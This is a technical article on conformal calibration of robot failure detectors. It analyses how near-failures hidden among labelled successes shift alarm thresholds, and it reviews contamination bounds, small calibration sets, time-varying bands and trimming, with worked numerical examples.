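The lemma follows from counting places in the ranking. Any near-failure above the threshold stays in the alarm region when the new rollout joins the list, so J is at least n₁d̂. The alarm region contains at most α(n+1) places, so clean successes occupy at most α(n+1) − n₁E[d̂] of them on average. Dividing by the number of clean successes, n₀+1, gives the lemma's bound.

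When near-failures have the top 20 scores, nine of those scores exceed the threshold, so d̂ = 0.45 and the bound is 0.05 − (20/180) × 0.40, or 0.6%. The true false-alarm rate is zero if near-failures always outscore clean successes. The bound is slightly higher because d̂ does not count the near-failure whose score sets the threshold.

If the 20 near-failures instead have the lowest 20 scores, the threshold is the 170th smallest clean maximum, and a new clean success exceeds it with probability 10/180, or 5.6%. The lemma gives the same probability, since d̂ = 0.

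The direction of the shift depends only on the top of the list. Suppose 18 of the 20 near-failures always have the lowest scores and the other two always have the highest. Near-failures then score lower than clean successes on average, but they hold two of the top ten places, and the false-alarm rate falls to 8/180, or 4.4%. Comparing the two groups' average scores can therefore give the wrong direction.

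Bashari and colleagues expect more than a fraction α of outliers to exceed the threshold when the score is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the outliers to defeat it. Their experiments support this. For robots, the score has to be accurate on near-failures, because a score that separates failed rollouts from successes very well can still respond weakly to a successful rollout in which the arm hit a shelf.

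### Bounds when the number of near-failures is random

An engineer who records 199 successes does not decide in advance how many will be near-failures. Clarkson and colleagues therefore treat each calibration point as a separate random draw, which is contaminated with probability ε. Let a and d now be averages over calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, their Lemma 1 amounts to

α − 1/(n+1) − ε(d − a) ≤ a ≤ α − ε(d − a).

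To derive it, start from the alarm rate for everything labelled successful, (1−ε)a + εd. Conformal calibration keeps this rate between α − 1/(n+1) and α. It can also be written as a + ε(d − a), and moving the second term to the other side gives the lemma. Solving the right-hand inequality for a gives

a ≤ (α − εd) / (1−ε).

The large-sample formula is thus an upper bound for a calibration set of any size.

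Neither version helps someone who knows nothing about d. Clarkson and colleagues offer a bound that replaces the gap between d and a with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance K, the largest difference between the two cumulative score distributions. The false-alarm rate is then at most α + εK. K can be as large as 1, so with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.45 the worst case is a false-alarm rate of 50%.

That worst case is far too pessimistic. Alarms on clean successes are a subset of the alarms on labelled successes, so (1−ε)a cannot exceed α, and a is at most α/(1−ε), which is 9.1% here. The bound α + εK is tighter only when K is below α/(1−ε), which means the two score distributions are nearly the same.

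*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves the limit α/(1−ε) under weaker assumptions. Each calibration point may have its own contaminating distribution, so the limit still holds if the robot mostly clips furniture on Monday and mostly drops packets on Tuesday. The contamination rate may also differ between recording sessions, in which case the average rate over the calibration set replaces ε.

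Their proof requires the rollouts to be independent and the clean successes to come from the same distribution as future ones. The rollouts are not independent if a loose gripper turns ten consecutive ones into near-failures, or if engineers kept restarting from the same awkward position until the robot succeeded.

### When the order of the scores settles the direction

Sometimes an engineer has reason to believe that a near-failure is at least as likely as a clean success to exceed any given score. This is first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, d is at least as large as a at any threshold, and the right-hand side of Lemma 1 then gives a ≤ α. Clarkson and colleagues point out that this is true for any contamination rate. The false-alarm guarantee for clean successes therefore still holds, although the detection rate may fall.

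The opposite ordering gives a slightly weaker conclusion. If clean successes are at least as likely as near-failures to exceed any given score, then d is at most a, and the left-hand side of the lemma gives only a ≥ α − 1/(n+1). Rounding in the calibration rule can hide a small increase. To be sure that the false-alarm rate is at least α, one needs

a − d ≥ 1 / (ε(n+1)).

With 199 rollouts and α = 0.05, any positive gap pushes the false-alarm rate above 5%. Rounding cannot offset the increase, because 5% of 200 is a whole number.

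The paper's paragraph on the opposite ordering names the wrong distribution as the dominant one. Only the average gap at the threshold matters for this result, but the paragraph requires the gap at every possible score, which is impossible because both cumulative curves start at 0 and end at 1.

Clarkson and colleagues illustrated both directions with a simulated regression in which the clean data had noise with a standard deviation of 1. They gave 20% of the data a different noise level, ranging from 0 to 5, and measured how often intervals calibrated on the mixture missed clean points. The miss rate was below the 10% target when the contaminating noise was larger than the clean noise and above it when the contaminating noise was smaller, with the changeover at roughly equal noise levels.

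### When near-failures score low

The equivalent for a robot is a near-failure that the detector scores as more normal than a clean success. How often this happens is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect it for some policies.

The demonstrations may contain the unsafe behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that people steering robots sometimes clip furniture. If many demonstrations of a task include the same knock against a drawer, the policy learns to reproduce it, and a detector trained on those demonstrations to measure unfamiliarity will score the knock as familiar. The rare rollout in which the arm goes around the drawer may then get a higher unfamiliarity score than the rollouts in which it hits the drawer.

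Detectors that measure uncertainty can fail in a similar way. Some sample several action sequences from the policy and raise the score when the samples disagree. A policy that always takes the direct route, pushing a bottle aside on the way, may produce nearly identical samples, so the score stays low even though the behavior is unsafe.

Duration can add to the effect, because a longer rollout has more chances to reach a high maximum score. If the safe route takes twice as long as the unsafe one, clean successes may have higher maximum scores than unsafe successes, even when their scores at a typical step are similar.

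In all these cases, near-failures fill the lower ranks of the calibration set and lower the threshold. The detector then raises more false alarms on the rollouts the operator would most like the robot to repeat, while most near-failures pass without an alarm. Suppose the maximum scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for clean rollouts and −1 for near-failures, and 20% of the calibration set are near-failures. The threshold falls from 1.64 to about 1.55, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.1%, close to the limit of 6.25%. Only about 0.5% of near-failures trigger an alarm. Removing near-failures from the calibration set would return the false-alarm rate to 5%, but the detector would still miss most of them because they tend to score lower than clean rollouts.

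Third, the score may not respond to the danger. A camera-based score, for example, may be the same whether the gripper presses on a shelf with 50 N or 300 N. If the high-force rollouts otherwise resemble clean successes, d equals a and the threshold does not change.

Real calibration sets can contain all of these at once, and their effects can cancel. Suppose the threshold is set so that 5% of labelled successes exceed it. Recovered slips are 4% of the labelled successes, and a quarter of them exceed the threshold. Habitual knocks are another 16%, and none of them do. The slips above the threshold then make up 1% of all labelled successes, and clean successes above it make up the other 4%. Clean successes are 80% of the set, so their false-alarm rate is 4/80, or 5%, which matches the target. A false-alarm rate on target is therefore not evidence that the calibration set is clean.

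### Lowering the target level

An operator who needs the false-alarm guarantee for clean successes, and who cannot rule out low-scoring near-failures, can calibrate at a stricter level. The worst-case rate at level α′ is α′/(1−ε). Setting this equal to the desired α gives

α′ = α(1−ε).

The engineer runs the usual rule with α′ in place of α. This requires an upper limit on the contamination rate ε, but the engineer doesn't have to identify any near-failures. If the true rate is below that limit, the guarantee still holds, with a threshold somewhat higher than necessary.

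| Upper limit on ε | Level α′ for a 5% target | Rank of the threshold among 199 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00% | 190th |
| 10% | 4.50% | 191st |
| 20% | 4.00% | 192nd |
| 45% | 2.75% | 195th |

In the example with 20 near-failures at the bottom of the list, moving the threshold from the 190th to the 191st maximum returns the false-alarm rate to exactly 5%. Nine of the 180 possible positions for a new clean success now lie above the threshold, instead of ten.

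The upper limit on contamination has to come from labelled data, and a small sample gives a loose limit. In the grocery trial, the measured contamination rate of 15% would suggest a level of 4.2%, but using it directly would be a mistake because the true rate could easily be higher. The upper end of the confidence interval, about 34%, gives a level of 3.3%. The limit also has to use the same written requirements that define a clean success for the operator.

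Zhang and colleagues proved that no correction milder than lowering the level to α(1−ε) is safe in general, although a milder one would preserve more detections. For any level α′ above α(1−ε), they construct clean and contaminating data for which the error rate on clean points exceeds α once the calibration set is large enough. Their construction gives every contaminated point a score of zero, the lowest possible value, so all of these points fall below the threshold and the error rate on clean points approaches α′/(1−ε). To justify a level above α(1−ε), an engineer needs evidence about how near-failures score.

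They also tested the correction with low-scoring contamination at rates from 0 to 95% and a target of 10%. The average error rate on clean points stayed between 9.6% and 10.3% on simulated data and ranged from 6.6% to 11.4% on four real datasets. The excess over 10% may come partly from reusing the same test data in every repetition. A simpler correction, subtracting the contamination rate ε from the target α, was much too strict. It gives an infinite threshold as soon as ε reaches α, so a robot with a 5% target and 5% contamination would have no working detector.

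The number of detections lost by using α(1−ε) depends on how near-failures score. If they score low, the correction restores the false-alarm rate the operator asked for, and the only detections lost are those gained because contamination had lowered the threshold. If they score high, the threshold was already too high and the correction raises it further.

| Contamination rate ε | Level used | Clean successes flagged | Near-failures flagged | Failures flagged |
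|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00% | 1.2% | 39% | 77% |
| 10% | 4.50% | 0.9% | 36% | 74% |
| 45% | 5.00% | 0.06% | 11% | 41% |
| 45% | 2.75% | 0.02% | 6% | 29% |

At 10% contamination, the detector misses few extra failures. At 45%, it misses 71% of failures instead of 59%, and the false alarms this prevents were already very rare.

In that situation the operator would prefer to correct in the other direction, using a level above α. Clarkson and colleagues developed such a correction for classifiers. It estimates how far the contaminated calibration data overshoot the target and lowers the threshold accordingly. On the images with 40% wrong labels, it reduced the average prediction set from 5.5 labels to 2.2, and the sets still included the true label 92% of the time. But the method requires knowing how often people mistake each class for each other class. For a failure detector, an engineer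 would need to know the share of near-failures that score above each candidate threshold, and can learn that only by finding some near-failures and looking at their scores.

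## How a few near-failures set the threshold in small robot calibration sets

In the 199-rollout example, replacing one clean success with a near-failure moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking of scores. Calibration sets from physical robots are often a tenth of that size, because a person has to reset the scene after every rollout and only successful rollouts are kept. In a set that small, a single near-failure's score can become the threshold.

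No published robot experiment appears to have varied only the number of near-failures in a calibration set. The effects below are therefore calculated, except where a paper reports a measurement.

### When the highest score becomes the threshold

The rank rule gives a finite threshold only if the set has at least 1/α − 1 rollouts, which is 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. At the 5% target, a set of 19 rollouts gives a rank of 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 maxima. It remains the highest maximum until the set reaches 39 rollouts, when it becomes the second highest.

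In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector for surgical robots on 19 successful rollouts with α = 0.05, which is exactly this limit.

If each labelled success has an independent chance ε of being a near-failure, a set of n rollouts contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 19 rollouts, the chance that at least one is a near-failure is 62% when ε is 5% and 95% when ε is 15%, the rate in the grocery trial. The next table shows the effect of those near-failures in the invented example, where maximum scores are normally distributed with means of 0 for clean successes, 2 for near-failures and 3 for failed rollouts.

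| Near-failures among the 19 rollouts | Chance of this number when ε = 5% | Clean successes flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 5.0% | 85% |
| 1 | 38% | 2.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.7% | 54% |

The detector flags 73% of failures on average over all the sets that could arise at ε = 5%, 12 percentage points fewer than with a clean set. In a very large set, the same contamination rate lowers detection by only about 6 points. The loss varies from set to set. Two engineers could each record 19 successes with the same robot and policy and get detectors that catch 85% and 70% of failures, because the second engineer's set includes one near-failure.

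The closest direct observation comes from *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for vision-language-action models. The paper warns that with 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, one outlier can raise the threshold significantly and lower the share of failures caught. An outlier here is any success with an unusually high score, so it may or may not be a near-failure.

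Low-scoring near-failures do much less damage in a small set. If one of the 19 rollouts is a near-failure that always scores below the clean successes, the threshold is the highest of the 18 clean scores, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 1/19, or 5.3%. With three such near-failures, the rate is 1/17, or 5.9%.

Recording more rollouts helps only if the contamination rate ε is below the target. In a set of 199, nine rollouts lie above the threshold, so the set can contain up to nine extreme near-failures without any of them setting the threshold. At ε = 2%, the chance of ten or more is under 1%, whereas a set of 19 has a 32% chance of containing at least one. But at ε = 5%, the set of 199 is more likely than not to contain ten or more.

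The operator is unlikely to spot the problem from the false-alarm rate, because the rate varies widely even among clean calibration sets. With 19 clean successes, it averages 5% across sets with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 199 successes. About one in seven of these smaller sets gives a rate above 10%, and half give a rate below 3.6%. A low false-alarm rate may therefore come from a contaminated threshold or from a clean set with one high score.

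### The sizes that published detectors use

Simulation makes it practical to collect large calibration sets. Xu and colleagues used between 97 and 989 successful rollouts per simulated task for FAIL-Detect. On physical robots, the sets are close to the minimum size or below it.

| Detector | Calibration successes on physical robots | Target false-alarm rates | Minimum for the lowest target |
|---|---|---|---|
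| FAIL-Detect | 17–30 | 5% | 19 |
| FIPER | 10 | 1–10% | 99 |
| SAFECAST | 14–19 | 10–90% | 9 |
| Robot-WATCHDOG | About 50 | 5–99% | 19 |

FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, used 50 successes per task in simulation. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) used 42 to 45 in simulation, and the table gives its numbers for ordinary conditions. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) calibrated on human demonstrations instead of policy rollouts, and the table gives the size for the two tasks recorded for the paper. FAIL-Detect and Robot-WATCHDOG also split their sets in two, and only one part determines how far the threshold lies above the average score.

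Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successes per run on their robot. They also tried a stricter procedure that certifies a detection rate and a false-alarm rate together. At least half of the robot runs had too few successes to certify any target, so the researchers left those results out.

If the required rank exceeds n, the size of the calibration set, the threshold is infinite. Huang, Cai and colleagues avoid this by allowing only target false-alarm rates of at least 1/(n+1). Römer and colleagues state the standard formula for the constant-threshold version of FIPER and average their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%. With ten rollouts, the formula gives a finite threshold only at the 10% target, because the required rank at the other nine is 11. A program that used the highest score instead would have a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9%, at all ten targets. With the 50 simulated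 rollouts, only the 1% target gives an infinite threshold.

Other detectors use a plain quantile, which always exists. The 95% quantile of n scores is the score with rank ⌈0.95n⌉, without the +1 that the ranking argument requires. The difference is negligible for 500 scores but not for 13, where the plain quantile is the highest score and a new clean success exceeds it with probability 1/14, or 7%. Rolland and colleagues describe their level as approximate and say the missing correction is not negligible with a few tens of demonstrations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses a plain quantile, at 90%. With ten scores, that would be the second-highest, giving a false-alarm rate of 2/11, or 18%.

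The lower threshold from a plain quantile does not protect against a near-failure in sets of fewer than 20 scores, because the plain 95% quantile is still the highest score.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a calibration procedure that is meant to reduce the influence of individual rollouts. It draws a random half of the calibration successes 32 times, computes a threshold from each half and averages the thresholds. With 38 successes and a 5% target, each half has 19 rollouts, and a near-failure with the highest score would set the threshold in about half of the draws. Averaging therefore reduces the near-failure's effect but does not remove it. The ranking argument also does not apply to an average of thresholds, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

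### How a time-varying band works

A constant threshold must lie above the highest score in a normal rollout. If scores usually peak when the gripper touches the towel, a smaller but abnormal rise when scores are normally low goes unnoticed. FAIL-Detect and several other detectors therefore use a threshold that rises and falls with the usual score during a rollout. Roboticists call it a conformal band, although only its upper edge triggers alarms.

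The construction has six steps.

1. Split the calibration successes at random into two groups, A and B.
2. At each time t, average the failure scores of the rollouts in A. This gives the mean curve μ(t).
3. Choose a scale s(t) from group A. It can be constant, or it can be larger at times when the scores in A vary more.
4. For each rollout j in group B, find its largest scaled deviation above the mean curve, Dⱼ = max over t of (scoreⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
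5. Take the (1−α) quantile of these largest deviations, with the rank correction if the guarantee is to be exact. Call it h.
6. Raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds μ(t) + h × s(t).

Step 4 reduces each rollout in B to one number, its largest scaled deviation, just as the constant rule reduces each rollout to its maximum score. A new rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its largest scaled deviation exceeds h, so the ranking argument applies to group B alone. The argument holds however the engineer obtains μ and s, provided they are obtained without using group B.

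Published versions of step 4 calculate the difference between the score and the mean in different ways. The appendix by Xu et al. prints it as the mean minus the score, which would measure how far a rollout falls below the mean. An upper threshold needs the score minus the mean. Römer et al. and Rolland et al. use the absolute difference, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee but also allows a rollout with unusually low scores to raise the upper threshold.

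Römer and colleagues compared threshold types in FIPER, averaging results over three simulated and two physical tasks. The band flagged 72% of failures and 16% of labelled successes, while a constant threshold flagged 59% of failures and 13% of successes. A simpler threshold that treats each time step separately flagged 91% of failures but also 35% of successes, and it has no false-alarm guarantee for the whole rollout. Many of the test rollouts took place under altered conditions, which may explain why even the band's false-alarm rate exceeded its targets of 1–10%.

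### Where one near-failure enters the band

A near-failure affects the band differently depending on which group it falls into. Suppose group A has seven rollouts. When the robot lifts the towel, their scores average 2, and the largest deviation from that average is 1. If the scale s at each time is the largest deviation in group A, then s = 1 at this moment. With h = 1.5, the threshold is 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5.

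If one of the seven is instead a near-failure in which the towel slips and the score reaches 16, and the other six still average 2, the mean rises to 4 and the largest deviation to 12. Assuming h stays at 1.5 because the largest deviations in group B occur at other times, the threshold at this moment becomes 4 + 1.5 × 12 = 22. A new slip with a score of 16 no longer triggers an alarm, and neither does a worse one with a score of 20. The detector has lost sensitivity at the moment when this robot tends to slip, even though the rest of the band may look normal.

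A constant scale limits how much near-failures raise the threshold. With a fixed allowance of 1.5 above the mean, the threshold at the slip would rise only from 3.5 to 5.5.

If the near-failure falls into group B instead, its largest scaled deviation is (16 − 2)/1 = 14. When group B has fewer than 20 rollouts, this number becomes h, and the whole band moves to 14 scale units above the mean. The detector then misses many failures unrelated to slipping.

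A late recovery can have a similar effect by delaying the rest of the rollout. The band compares rollouts at the same time after the start, so a robot that spends five seconds picking up a dropped towel reaches every later phase five seconds behind the mean curve. Its score can deviate from the mean long after the recovery. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold partly because time-varying ones do not suit tasks whose rollouts differ greatly in length.

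Xu and colleagues' scaling step guards against extreme curves by ranking the rollouts in group A by their largest absolute deviation from the mean curve and leaving roughly the top 5% out of the scale. This rule excludes 11 to 14 curves for the half of their simulated policies that had 224 to 296 rollouts in group A, but only one for the other half, which had 27 to 34. It excludes none when group A has fewer than 19 rollouts, and on the physical robots group A had fewer than ten. Most of the robot tests used the constant scale instead. The exception was a policy for wiping up a spill, where the scale came from five or six curves with none excluded.

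The safeguard is only partial, even in a large set. The excluded curves still count towards the mean, group B has no exclusions, and if more than 5% of group A are extreme near-failures, some of them still affect the scale. Rolland and colleagues also consider using the largest deviation over all the curves in group A as the scale, although their main results use a constant one. An engineer could replace the mean curve with the median at each time and use a constant scale. The ranking argument would still hold, and a single near-failure in group A would hardly affect the band, but near-failures in group B still could.

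Detectors that combine two scores have two thresholds that a near-failure can raise. FIPER raises an alarm only when an observation score and an action score both exceed their thresholds, so a near-failure that raises either threshold can prevent the alarm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of its scores exceeds its threshold, so if a near-failure raises one threshold, the other score can still trigger the alarm. This approach needs more calibration data. To keep false alarms from the two thresholds below 5% in total, an engineer can give each a target of 2.5%, which requires at least 39 rollouts.

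### When the score learns near-failures as normal

The calculations so far treat the failure score as fixed. But many scores come from a model that learns what success looks like, and near-failures in its training data can lead it to score a slip as normal.

FIPER's observation score uses two neural networks that receive the same features of the camera image. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful rollouts. The failure score is the distance between the two outputs, so it is low for images similar to those in the training rollouts. If one of the ten training rollouts contains a slip, the second network also learns to reproduce the first one's output on images of that slip, and similar slips in later rollouts will probably get lower scores.

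Römer and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the same rollouts they used to train the network, which can make near-failures harder to find. A near-failure such as a slip may get an ordinary score in the calibration set because the network has already trained on it. Sorting the set by score would then not bring it to the top, even though a new, slightly different slip would score high.

Using separate data for training and calibration removes this second problem but leaves the first. Rolland and colleagues train on one half of their demonstrations and calibrate on the other. If 10% of the demonstrations contain a bump, about 10% of each half will. Training then fits the score to the bumps in one half, and calibration sets the threshold to allow for those in the other.

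Slips in the training data can lower the score of a later slip even before a threshold is set. One of the two VLA-FAIL scores is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the policy's internal features lie from their average in the training data, relative to their usual spread. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in clean demonstrations and a value of 6 during a slip. The squared distance is then 36. If 5% of the training images show such slips, the mean rises to 0.3 and the variance to about 2.7, so the same slip scores 5.7²/2.7, or about 12, a third of its original score.

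Detectors that also train on failed rollouts get conflicting labels. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from a vision-language-action model's internal features, with one label per rollout. Training pushes the score down at every step of a rollout labelled a success, including any steps where the object slips, and pushes it up at every step of a failure.

The score a detector learns to give a slip depends on its training loss. In the grocery trial, four of the six slips or early drops ended in success. Suppose the features looked the same in all six and the rollouts were equally long. One version of the detector uses a loss that is linear in the score. Lowering the score at the slip would reduce that loss in four rollouts and increase it in two, so training would push the score towards zero. The other version uses cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and its score would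 settle near 2/6, the share of slips that ended in failure. Labels for individual steps, like those in *FailureSpot*, avoid this conflict because they mark the slip as failing even when the robot recovers.

Engineers may have good reason to keep recoveries in the policy's training data. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a person pulled a towel away after the first fold, and the policy could sometimes recover because some demonstrations included similar recoveries. But if the score model trains separately from the policy, engineers can leave the recoveries out of the score model's data.

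### Bands from altered conditions

The crumpled-towel experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to comparing clean and contaminated calibration on a robot. They calibrated one band on 30 successes under ordinary conditions and another on 17 successes with the crumpled towel. If some of the 17 were slow and jerky enough to count as failures, the second set was contaminated.

In the difficult robot settings, the ordinary band sometimes gave a true-negative rate (the share of labelled successes without an alarm) close to zero. The true-positive rate (the share of failures with an alarm) is then not very informative, because a detector that flags nearly everything also flags nearly every failure. Bands from the altered conditions generally balanced the two rates better.

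The test sets were small and unequal. The policy succeeded in 29 of 50 rollouts with the crumpled towel. Xu and colleagues could test the ordinary band on all 50, but calibrating the other band took 17 of the successes, and they tested it on 20 rollouts with 12 successes and 8 failures. In that smaller set, classifying one success differently changes the true-negative rate by about 8 percentage points, and classifying one failure differently changes the true-positive rate by 12.5.

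The small sets also limited how much the target false-alarm rate, α, could change the detector. Xu and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and found that both rates changed less on the robots than in simulation, which they attribute to the limited number of rollouts. The width of the crumpled-towel band came from 13 deviations. For any α below 7.7%, the plain quantile of 13 numbers is the largest of them, so targets of 1% and 5% give the same detector.

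This is only indirect evidence about near-failures, because the towel's shape and the objects on the table changed along with the quality of the folding. These successes may have scored higher because of the unfamiliar spatula beside the towel. If so, they were clean, and the second band was a sound correction for a new setting.

SAFECAST has the same limitation. Rajaprakash and colleagues added successes with distracting objects, reworded instructions and other changes to the calibration set, without retraining the score. For the policy π₀ on a physical robot, this increased the set from 14 successes to 23 and raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.45. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. For a second policy, π₀-FAST, adding 12 successes left F1 at 0.75. These scores are averages over targets from 10% to 90%, and an alarm on every rollout would have scored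 0.73 for π₀ and 0.77 for π₀-FAST. F1 also counts an alarm on any labelled success as a false alarm, so it cannot show whether the larger set made the detector miss near-failures.

To test this directly, an engineer could record successes under fixed conditions and have people use the written requirements to separate the near-failures from the rest. The same score could then be calibrated on many small sets containing zero, one, two or more near-failures. Recalibrating only requires sorting the stored scores again, so a few hundred rollouts would be enough to measure how much each near-failure shifts the threshold.

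## Discarding suspicious rollouts without reviewing them

An engineer who suspects that near-failures have raised the threshold can delete the most suspicious rollouts and calibrate again, which is called trimming. Trimming takes seconds and doesn't require watching any recordings. But some of the deleted rollouts may be clean successes, and losing those can cause more false alarms.

### Deleting the highest failure scores

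The simplest rule deletes the rollouts with the highest maximum failure scores. Suppose it removes every near-failure and also a share r of the clean successes. In a large calibration set, a share 1−α of the remaining rollouts score at or below the new threshold. These make up (1−α)(1−r) of all clean successes. The deleted clean successes all score above the threshold, because the rule picked them for scoring higher than the rest. Hence

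false-alarm rate = 1 − (1−α)(1−r).

This is the highest false-alarm rate that deleting a given share of clean successes can cause, provided no near-failures remain. With a 5% target, the false-alarm rate is 6.0% if the rule deletes 1% of clean successes, 9.8% if it deletes 5%, and 14.5% if it deletes 10%.

Repeating the procedure raises the false-alarm rate further. About 5% of any large calibration set lies above its own threshold, so every round finds more rollouts that look suspicious. If an engineer starts with a clean set and three times deletes everything above the threshold and recalibrates, the false-alarm rate reaches 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

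In the 199-rollout example, deleting the top 20 leaves 179 rollouts, and the threshold becomes the 171st smallest maximum. A new rollout then triggers an alarm if it ranks in the top 29 of all 200, rather than the top ten. The false-alarm rate is (29 − E[J])/180, where J is the number of near-failures in the top 29.

| Scores of the 20 near-failures | False-alarm rate before trimming | After deleting the top 20 |
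|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest | 0% | 5.0% |
| Ten highest, ten lowest | 0% | 10.6% |
| Distributed like clean successes | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| The 20 lowest | 5.6% | 16.1% |

Trimming restores the calibration in the first row. In the last row, it deletes 20 clean successes but no near-failures, so the rate rises above 14.5%.

Knowing exactly how many rollouts are near-failures does not solve the problem. The table uses the earlier invented example, with normally distributed scores, and shows the result when 10% of the calibration set are near-failures and the engineer deletes the 10% with the highest scores.

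| Calibration set | Threshold | Clean successes flagged | Near-failures flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% | 77% |
| Top 10% deleted | 1.40 | 8% | 73% | 95% |
| Clean successes only | 1.64 | 5.0% | 64% | 91% |

Trimming the top 10% removes too many rollouts because it deletes some clean successes, while some near-failures with ordinary scores remain. Deleting 6.2% would have given the correct threshold, but finding that number requires knowing how near-failures score. Bashari and colleagues call this method Naive-Trim and warn that it can raise the false alarm rate above the target.

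Balanced accuracy, a common performance measure, can hide the overshoot. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, for example, uses it to compare detectors. In the invented example, balanced accuracy on failures and clean successes is about 93% for both the trimmed and the correct threshold. An engineer who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss that the trimmed detector exceeds its false-alarm target by more than half.

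Deleting even one rollout from a small calibration set can spoil the threshold. Huang, Cai and colleagues used 19 successes for each surgical task with a 5% target, so deleting one would make the threshold infinite. With 20 clean successes, deleting the highest-scoring one leaves a finite threshold, but it equals the second highest of the original scores, so the false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

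Deleting the group B rollouts that deviate most from the mean curve causes the same problem for a time-varying band. Xu and colleagues' exclusion rule avoids it by leaving group B unchanged.

### What remains after trimming by a second score

An engineer can instead delete rollouts based on a score that the alarm doesn't use. For example, they could delete rollouts with high contact forces and then calibrate a camera-based failure score on the rest. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses this kind of trimming for a cut-off that the engineer chooses without using the calibration set.

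The remaining rollouts come from the distribution of labelled successes whose trimming score is at or below the cut-off. The ranking argument holds for a future rollout from that distribution. But some future clean successes will have trimming scores above the cut-off, and the calibration set no longer represents them.

Let w₀ be the share of clean successes that trimming keeps and w₁ the share of near-failures that it keeps. If the contamination rate was ε before trimming, the remaining contamination rate is

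ε′ = εw₁ / ((1−ε)w₀ + εw₁).

The numerator counts the near-failures that remain, and the denominator counts everything that remains. The next table starts from a contamination rate of 20%.

| Clean successes kept | Near-failures kept | Remaining contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 50% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 13.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 20.0% |
| 95% | 100% | 20.8% |

Trimming affects the contamination rate only through the ratio w₁/w₀. If it keeps both groups at the same rate, the contamination rate does not change, however many rollouts the engineer deletes.

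The formula also shows how well the trimming score must separate near-failures from clean successes. To reduce contamination from 20% to below 5%, the breakdown point for a 5% target, the fraction of near-failures that trimming keeps must be less than 21% of the fraction of clean successes it keeps. If contamination starts at 45%, roughly the rate in the simulated kitchen tasks, that limit drops to 6.4%.

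Trimming can also distort the scores of the clean successes that remain. Let M be a clean success's maximum failure score and x any possible value of the threshold. Among clean successes,

P(M ≤ x | kept) − P(M ≤ x) = [P(M ≤ x and kept) − P(M ≤ x) × P(kept)] / w₀.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between scoring at most x and being kept after trimming. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if trimming tends to keep low-scoring clean successes, which makes the remaining scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

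Let Δ₀ be the largest value of this difference over all x, or zero if it is never positive. Let Δ₁ be the corresponding number for the remaining near-failures, again compared with all clean successes. Wang's bound for the false-alarm rate is then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1−ε′)Δ₀ + ε′Δ₁.

Wang states the bound for coverage, the probability that a prediction region contains a new clean data point. For a failure detector, coverage is the probability that a clean success triggers no alarm, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the coverage.

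The first added term is the penalty for deleting clean successes selectively. The second covers remaining near-failures that score too low. If the remaining near-failures are at least as likely as clean successes to exceed any given score, Δ₁ is zero. The bound does not measure how many failures the detector may still miss because of these near-failures.

Wang proves that Δ₀ cannot exceed the share of clean successes deleted, r = 1−w₀. Trimming by the failure score itself reaches this maximum. All the remaining clean successes score at or below the cut-off, compared with only 1−r of the original ones, so the difference is r. For a 5% target and r = 10%, the bound gives 15%, close to the exact worst case of 14.5%. A trimming score unrelated to the failure score could delete the same number of clean successes without distorting the threshold.

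### What happened in Wang's experiments

Wang tested trimming on simulated regression data and on census data, with no robots involved. The target error rate was 10% throughout.

In the main simulation, 20% of the 320 calibration points were contaminated. The contaminated points had inputs centred at 6, compared with 0 for clean points, but their outputs lay close to the predicted line, so they had low scores, like near-failures that a detector scores as unusually normal. The trimming score measured how unusual the input was, and Wang set its cut-off to keep about 95%, 97.5% or 99% of clean points.

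| Calibration data | Clean points kept | Coverage of clean points | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 100% | 0.871 | 12.9% |
| Strictest cut-off | 94.9% | 0.886 | 11.4% |
| Middle cut-off | 97.5% | 0.891 | 10.9% |
| Loosest cut-off | 99.0% | 0.895 | 10.5% |
| Clean data only | 100% | 0.898 | 10.2% |

All three cut-offs removed almost every contaminated point, so stricter trimming only deleted more clean points. The deleted clean points tended to have high scores, because unusual inputs also had noisier outputs in this simulation.

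A larger calibration set did not remove this distortion. In a separate run with a strict cut-off, the error rate was 11.2% with 320 points and 11.1% with 10,000.

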